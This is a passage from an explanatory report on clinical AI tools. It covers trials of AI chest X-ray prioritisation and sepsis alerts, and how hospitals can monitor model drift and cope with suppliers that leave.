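| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

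The ratios compare geometric means, a type of average that a few very long waits distort less than they do an ordinary mean. Only the time to a report changed significantly. The typical wait for diagnosis was 2% shorter with prioritisation, but the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly eight days shorter to seven days longer on a 46-day wait. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of ten days, and a smaller gain remains possible. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

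The figure for any later CT scan is hard to interpret because it includes scans done months later for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore also looked only at scans within 14 days, but that comparison would miss a patient whose scan moved from the third week into the second. On days with prioritisation, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a scan within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. Prioritisation may have brought a few scans forward, or the days may have differed by chance.

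### Thirteen hours out of 46 days

Prioritisation brought the typical report forward by 13 hours, about 1% of a 46-day wait. Even if every later step had also happened 13 hours sooner, a trial with 558 cancers could not have detected the difference. The faster report would have mattered only if it had led to a much faster next step.

After the report, staff still have to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and discuss the case at a meeting of specialists. Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. In the trial, 241 patients had a scan within 72 hours on prioritisation days and 236 on other days. Same-day scans numbered 88 and 84 respectively. Nationally, the median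 wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025.

Weak detection does not explain the result, because the tool marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer (90%), though not necessarily the tumour.

In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it changed access to CT scans as well as the reporting of X-rays.

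Two before-and-after studies of AI prioritisation found faster care, but the hospitals reorganised their services at the same time. In the Scottish study, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital added the AI tool, another radiologist, administrative support and a "pathway navigator", so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays requested by GPs. That conclusion is reasonable where a report takes about two days, but a department with a three-week backlog could save far more than 13 hours. The trial also did not measure whether patients with an emergency such as a pneumothorax were treated sooner.

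Missed cancers caused much longer delays than the queue did. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the X-ray was abnormal according to both the tool and the report. It was 106 days for the 53 patients with cancer whose X-rays were marked abnormal by the tool but reported as normal. Acting on the tool's marks might have helped some of them, but most such disagreements are false alarms. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the tool and the report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 21,511. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which the person reporting had clearly made a mistake.

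Finding missed cancers may still be a better use for these tools than sorting the queue. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study that used AI on nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays and identified 209 undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 2,400 X-rays. LungIMPACT cannot show whether AI helps find missed cancers, because staff had the tool's marks on every day of the trial.

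### The second phase of the AI Diagnostic Fund evaluation

The team that studied how 66 NHS trusts bought and installed AI tools for chest diagnostics also examined what happened once the tools were in use. Ramsay's *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* set out a plan to study three trusts in depth and up to nine more in less detail. Three of the researchers described the results in a Nuffield Trust interview, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), eight days before the LungIMPACT paper appeared.

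Where the researchers could measure it, the tools prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. Staff were more likely to report suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. Some trusts then followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers could not say why. Results were better in trusts without a serious shortage of CT capacity.

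These findings fit LungIMPACT well. In both studies, the tools flagged most of the suspicious X-rays and staff reported those sooner, but a faster report did little for patients who then had to wait for a scan. Trusts with spare CT capacity had better results, as expected if scanning was the bottleneck. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though, because trusts with enough scanners may also be better organised in other ways.

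The evaluation also found that overall costs were lower than just before the tools arrived, and that patients' health was slightly better, as measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The health gain was consistent across the analyses but negligible. The economic case for the tools therefore depends almost entirely on the savings, and the researchers acknowledge gaps in the data on installation costs. Such gaps are common. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review of 31 economic studies of AI in radiology. Nearly all of them found the tool cost-effective, but fewer than half had counted the cost of adopting it.

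Woznitza and colleagues, by contrast, call the costs of prioritisation "considerable and avoidable". The two teams made different comparisons. The evaluation compared trusts using AI with the time before they had any, so the savings it reported could come from help with reading X-rays or from unrelated changes in the department. LungIMPACT compared AI that reorders the queue with the same AI without reordering. A tool could save money overall even if its prioritisation feature were worthless. LungIMPACT's economic analysis, which will also compare AI with no AI, will be published separately.

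When the UK government announced its plan to put these tools in every trust, it cited early data that radiologists now analysed scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days previously "for the most complex cases". If the 8 days covers only complex cases and the 4 days covers all cases, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Both figures measure the time to analyse a scan, which LungIMPACT found could fall without leading to an earlier diagnosis.

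Before buying a tool, a trust can check for this problem by timing each step from X-ray to treatment. If patients wait two days for a report and 15 days for a CT scan, another CT session each week may help them more than a faster report. Many trusts would struggle to time these steps, as the evaluators found them poorly equipped to monitor their own services.

### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

An alert is more likely to help with sepsis, because a delay of hours matters and the staff who can treat the patient are already in the department. The COMPOSER sepsis model went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* attributes a fall in deaths to the model.

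If COMPOSER's hourly score is above the threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for the score appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. A nurse who chooses to notify a doctor can send the message from the alert. The alert then stays silent for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer.

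The team chose nurses to receive the alert because they open their patients' charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the right chart in time. The alert leaves out patients who have already started the standard sepsis treatment. Wardi, one of the developers, told Brooks that nobody needs a machine-learning model to suspect sepsis in a patient who arrives with a fever, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure. Leaving out patients already being treated avoids part of the problem in Maastricht, where doctors had made a plan before they saw the score.

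Nurses answered most alerts and closed only about 6% without answering. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and in more than half of their answers, nurses said they would notify a doctor.

The study covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 23 months before COMPOSER went live and 1,152 in the five months after. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A drop of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance in groups of this size. The study reports a larger benefit of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives, because it compares the 9.5% with a statistical model's estimate that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER.

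More than half of the benefit therefore depends on a rise in deaths that the model predicted but that was not observed. Some adjustment was necessary because the period after go-live ran from December to April, and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But every department in the hospital had the alert, so there was no comparison group to show how patients would have done that winter without it.

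As with version 2 of Epic's model, the alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If it led doctors to order these for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no patient did better. The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 a day before the alert went live to 7.9 after. Winter could explain the increase, and average severity was about the same in both periods, which makes a large change in who was counted less likely.

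Some evidence suggests how the alert could have saved lives. Patients received the full set of recommended treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%. They also received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. However, nurses probably did so for the patients who looked most ill, and doctors might have treated those patients quickly anyway.

Treatment improved at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly at only one. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other, a specialist referral centre, may have had conditions that timely treatment could not overcome. They add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were observing them. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics,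 even though most of COMPOSER's alerts are false. The model may well have saved lives, but this study alone cannot establish that it did.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

In a stepped-wedge trial, sites switch an alert on at different times in a random order. Researchers can then compare sites with and without the alert in the same month, to separate its effect from that of the season. Scott and colleagues used this design to test a machine-learning alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that 39.0% of patients received early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert had no material effect on the time to antibiotics either.

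Other randomised trials have found modest benefits. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one at a Thai hospital, where 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with an alert, compared with 60.1% without. The model behind the alert had an AUROC of 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so there was little delay for the alert to reduce.

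The same review covers a trial of 598 emergency patients that used Epic's original sepsis score, which performed poorly at Michigan. The software in this trial also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 days to 24.1. This was a small trial at one hospital, but it suggests that a mediocre model can help if its alert reaches someone who can speed up treatment.

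The best evidence that alerts can save lives comes from a trial of a tool that used a basic scoring rule instead of machine learning. SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards, found fewer deaths in hospital with screening (Arabi and colleagues, 2025, covered by Critical Care Reviews).

Another large trial, SEPTIC, examines who should receive the alert. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists 25,668 patients in four randomised groups, with separate alerts for nurses and prescribing clinicians. The trial can therefore compare the two directly, whereas the San Diego team had to rely on its own judgement when it chose nurses.

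## Keeping a tool running: drift, updates and suppliers that leave

A hospital may use a tool for years, but studies of its benefit often cover only the first few months. The COMPOSER study in San Diego, for instance, followed patients for five months after the tool went live. A tool that works well at first can become less accurate without anyone altering it, because the patients and the software around it keep changing. The supplier may also replace the model or go out of business.

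### What can change

Drift often begins with a change in patients or practice, as it did for Michigan's infection model when new units opened during the pandemic. New treatment guidance can also cause drift. If doctors start giving a drug as a precaution, a model that learned to treat the drug as a sign of illness will overestimate risk.

Changes in the laboratory or the radiology department can be more abrupt. If a laboratory switched its D-dimer results from nanograms to micrograms, the new numbers would be 1,000 times smaller, and a model that didn't check units would treat them all as very low. A new brand of CT scanner may label its images with terms that don't match the routing rule, so the model doesn't receive them.

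Updates to the record software can also change a model's inputs. One such update renamed medications at Stanford during the trial by Kim and colleagues. Differences in medication data can affect accuracy. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication history with the warehouse version for the same patients, the Michigan infection model's AUROC rose by 0.018.

A move to another EHR is the largest change of this kind. The hospital has to rebuild the mapping for every input, and some history may not transfer in a form the model can read. Stanford's magnesium model, for example, uses laboratory results from the past 14 days and medication orders from the past 28. If neither transferred, the model would score every inpatient on the first day as if they had had no recent tests or drugs. The laboratory history would take two weeks to rebuild and the medication history four. The hospital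 should switch the model off during the move and run another silent trial before switching it back on.

The supplier can also change the model, in some cases under a plan that FDA has already authorised. When Epic replaced its sepsis model, hospitals needed new alert thresholds. At Michigan, leaving the threshold at 6 instead of raising it to 14 would have produced more alerts, including more false ones. The four health systems studied kept the old version running silently for comparison, which is a sensible precaution with any major update.

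Hospitals know about many of these changes in advance. Yan and colleagues point out that this gives a team time to adjust its models, but only if whoever schedules the upgrade knows which models depend on the system.

### Monitoring, step by step

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. It scores 1,000 patients a month and flags 100, of whom 40 deteriorate, so its positive predictive value is 40%.

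**Hospitals should log each prediction.** Stanford's DEPLOYR saves the score, the time and the inputs. The log should also record which version of the model produced the score, which a clinician quoted in *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021) wanted for audits. It should also record whether staff saw the alert, because otherwise the hospital cannot later separate the model's accuracy from the effect of acting on its predictions.

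Checking a model's predictions against outcomes means waiting a few days for deterioration, but six months for a model that predicts death within six months. In the meantime, the team can check whether the inputs and scores still resemble those from development. SickKids in Toronto does this every night, using data from the previous month. For each input, its software calculates the share of values that are missing or out of range, and how widely the values vary. It also calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

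These checks would eventually detect the change in D-dimer units, but perhaps not immediately, because after one day only about 3% of the month's values would be in the new unit. A separate check on the latest day's data would detect it sooner.

**Comparisons between periods and patient groups.** With 100 alerts a month, the positive predictive value will usually vary between about 30% and 50% by chance alone, so a single month at 35% is weak evidence of a change. A group of patients who receive a tenth of the alerts needs ten months of data for the same precision. Frequent checks on many groups also produce false warnings. A team that checks eight groups every month makes 96 comparisons a year, and about five will fall outside their expected range by chance.

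Yan and colleagues suggest that the clinical team choose the sensitivity or positive predictive value below which the model needs adjustment. In this example, the team might act if the positive predictive value falls below 30% in two consecutive months. It should first check for a broken data feed or a changed code, since retraining will not fix either. If the data is sound, the team can adjust the probabilities, retrain the model or retire it. SickKids expects some models to have a limited life.

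Waiting for a second bad month prevents most false warnings but exposes another month's patients to a model that may be faulty. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes monitoring that repeats the original validation from monitoring designed to minimise this exposure. For an alert that leads to risky treatment, minimising exposure seems more important, even if it means investigating more false warnings.

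### When a successful alert makes its model look worse

Measured accuracy may fall because the alert is working rather than because the model has become worse, and the thresholds above do not allow for this. Suppose the hospital's figures come from a silent trial and that, after go-live, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the deteriorations among them.

| Each month | Silent trial | After go-live |
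|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as before, and 20 fewer patients deteriorate each month. But its positive predictive value has fallen below the threshold for action, and the team might switch it off. Retraining could be worse, because patients like those it flagged would appear to be at lower risk in the new data. The retrained model would flag fewer of them, and they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Corbin and colleagues warn that updating a model without allowing for this feedback can do more harm than good.

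A model's accuracy can also rise after go-live when the model is causing harm. If it predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold intensive treatment, the death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) demonstrates this effect. It also shows that a model whose probabilities match outcomes equally well before and after go-live is not useful for treatment decisions. If staff had acted on the predictions and changed patients' outcomes, the probabilities should have matched less well after go-live.

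A hospital therefore has to monitor patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. But simply comparing outcomes before and after go-live has the same weakness as the COMPOSER study, because other things change at the same time.

### Withholding some alerts at random

One solution is to hide a random share of the alerts. If the hospital hides 10%, then in an average month staff do not see the alerts for 10 of the 100 flagged patients, and 4 of those 10 deteriorate. To estimate accuracy, the team leaves out the 90 flagged patients whose alerts staff saw and counts each patient with a hidden alert ten times. This gives 40 deteriorations among 100 flagged patients. Another 10 patients deteriorate among the 900 unflagged, as usual. The positive predictive value is again 40% and the sensitivity 80%.

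Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested this method in a simulation with three models that predict laboratory results. The feedback differed slightly, because an alert that persuades a doctor to cancel a test removes the result instead of changing it. For each model, they used 10,000 real orders from 2020 and deleted the results of tests for which an alert would have appeared. The ordinary calculation underestimated AUROC by up to 20%. Withholding 5% of alerts and reweighting the results recovered the true figure on average, but estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

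The ethical objection is that some patients lose a warning that could have helped them. In the example, 4 of the patients whose alerts are withheld deteriorate each month, and alerts would have prevented 2 of those deteriorations. One month's estimate is also very imprecise because it depends on only 10 patients. After ten months, the hospital would have 100 such patients and could estimate the positive predictive value at roughly 30% to 50%, but 20 patients would have deteriorated because their alerts were withheld. If the hospital withheld only 2% of alerts, it would need 50 months to reach the same precision, and the same number of patients would be harmed.

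Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen do not discuss this objection, but it is weak for their models, because a patient whose alert they withheld would only have had a blood test that was probably unnecessary. The objection is much stronger for sepsis, though random withholding is still defensible while nobody knows whether the alert helps, because it also works as a randomised trial. In the example, 40% of flagged patients deteriorate without a visible alert and 20% with one. A hospital with evidence that clear should stop withholding alerts and accept less certain monitoring.

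Hospitals can monitor a model's accuracy without hiding its predictions from doctors. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers using only patients who received standard care, and proposes checking whether predicted probabilities match outcomes among patients with similar characteristics. Such methods depend on assumptions about why some patients received treatment and others did not. If doctors treat the patients who look most ill, and the record does not capture how ill they look, the untreated patients will be healthier than their data suggests and the model will appear to overestimate risk.

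### How many hospitals monitor their models

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated or monitored at least some of them after go-live, and 58% had done so for all or most, according to Chang and colleagues. Another 18% of respondents did not know. Earlier surveys did not cover this, so there is no trend. Only about half of hospitals responded, as with the figures for local testing. A single check a month after go-live would count as "evaluation or monitoring", so the share that would notice gradual drift is probably lower.

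England has no comparable figure, but researchers who evaluated the AI Diagnostic Fund told the Nuffield Trust that many trusts were poorly equipped to measure the tools' impact and lacked the necessary data. One of the researchers, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, was surprised by the extent of the problem and said it had apparently not affected which sites received funding. The first phase of the evaluation produced a framework for monitoring such tools, but trusts that cannot link their imaging data to later diagnoses can make little use of it.

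A trust could buy monitoring software instead of building it, but it would still have to supply the outcome data. The UK regulator's AI Airlock programme included a case study of one such product, FAMOS from Newton's Tree, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report Final*.

### When the supplier leaves

One trust in the AI Diagnostic Fund evaluation had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. The researchers did not name the trust or the supplier. A tool that runs in the supplier's cloud stops when nobody pays for the servers. A tool on the hospital's own computers might keep running for a while, but nobody would be left to correct faults, investigate safety reports or adapt it to a new scanner.

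How dangerous this is depends on what the hospital uses the tool for. LungIMPACT detected no delay in diagnosis on days without prioritisation, which is reassuring about tools that only reorder GP-requested X-rays. At Vestre Viken in Norway, by contrast, patients with negative results from the fracture tool generally go home. If that tool stopped, the hospital would immediately need staff to read the X-rays while patients waited. Those staff may also be out of practice, although Sherlaw-Johnson listed AI's long-term effect on staff training and skills among the questions researchers have not yet tested.

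Behold.ai, a British company, supplied chest X-ray software to the NHS, including a trust in Somerset that started testing it in 2022. In January 2025 the company entered administration, a UK insolvency procedure, after winning no contracts under the AI Diagnostic Fund (*Digital health startup Behold.ai enters administration*, Digital Health News, 2025). Losing one programme may not have been the only cause, but a disadvantage of buying tools nationally is that it can push losing suppliers out of the market. Hospitals that already use a losing supplier's product should plan for that possibility.

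A supplier can also leave while it is solvent. In September 2025, Bayer confirmed that it would close its Calantic imaging platform and discontinue the services of Blackford, the platform company it had bought in 2023. At the time, Blackford offered more than 150 applications from over 60 developers, according to Ridley's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*. Bayer promised to fulfil existing contracts and keep a core team to support customers. An analyst told Ridley that the two platforms accounted for nearly 10% of spending on radiology AI platforms. Some hospitals may not have realised that the closure could affect them, because GE HealthCare had agreed to build Blackford's platform into its own PACS products.

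Blackford did not close in the end. The investment firm Sopris Capital (2026) announced on 9 October 2026 that it had bought the company, and less than two weeks later it merged Blackford into another company, Azra AI. By then the platform had more than 130 applications from over 45 developers, according to PE Hub's *Sopris Capital folds ex-Bayer unit Blackford Analysis into Azra AI* (2026). These totals are lower than the earlier ones, which suggests that some applications left the platform, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Before the sale was announced, customers had spent 13 months deciding whether to replace a platform that might not survive. Those who stayed risked having no replacement ready if it closed, and those who left paid for a move that proved avoidable.

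### What a contract can and cannot protect

Hospitals can negotiate terms that make a supplier's exit less disruptive, but each has limits.

| Contract term | How it helps | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a service ends | Gives the hospital time to buy and install a replacement | Keep an insolvent company running |
| Export of results in a standard format | Keeps past findings and measurements readable | Transfer the model, or make a new tool's scores comparable with the old ones |
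| Access to logs | Preserves evidence for safety investigations and a baseline for the next tool | Recover logs that the hospital had not copied before the servers shut down |
| Agreed fallback procedure | Tells staff how to work without the tool | Supply the extra staff this may require |

The notice a supplier must give before withdrawing a tool should reflect how long it takes to replace. In the three NHS networks that researchers studied in depth, the first trusts began using their tools 13 to 19 months after the fund's launch. At that pace, a hospital with six months' notice would have no tool for 7 to 13 months. A second purchase should be faster, because the hospital already has a specification and experienced staff, but it would still need new safety documents and local testing.

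Bayer's promise to fulfil its contracts was valuable because Bayer had the money to keep it. A bankrupt supplier may break every term, and a hospital that sues for damages may recover little. The most useful protections therefore work without the supplier's cooperation. The hospital can copy the tool's results and logs to its own systems every day, and rehearse the fallback by switching the tool off for a shift when enough staff are available.

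Some hospitals may also ask the supplier to deposit its software with a third party, which would release it to the hospital if the company failed. A hospital with engineers could then keep the tool running, but it would still need someone to take over the maker's legal duties. Most hospitals would find this harder than buying another product.
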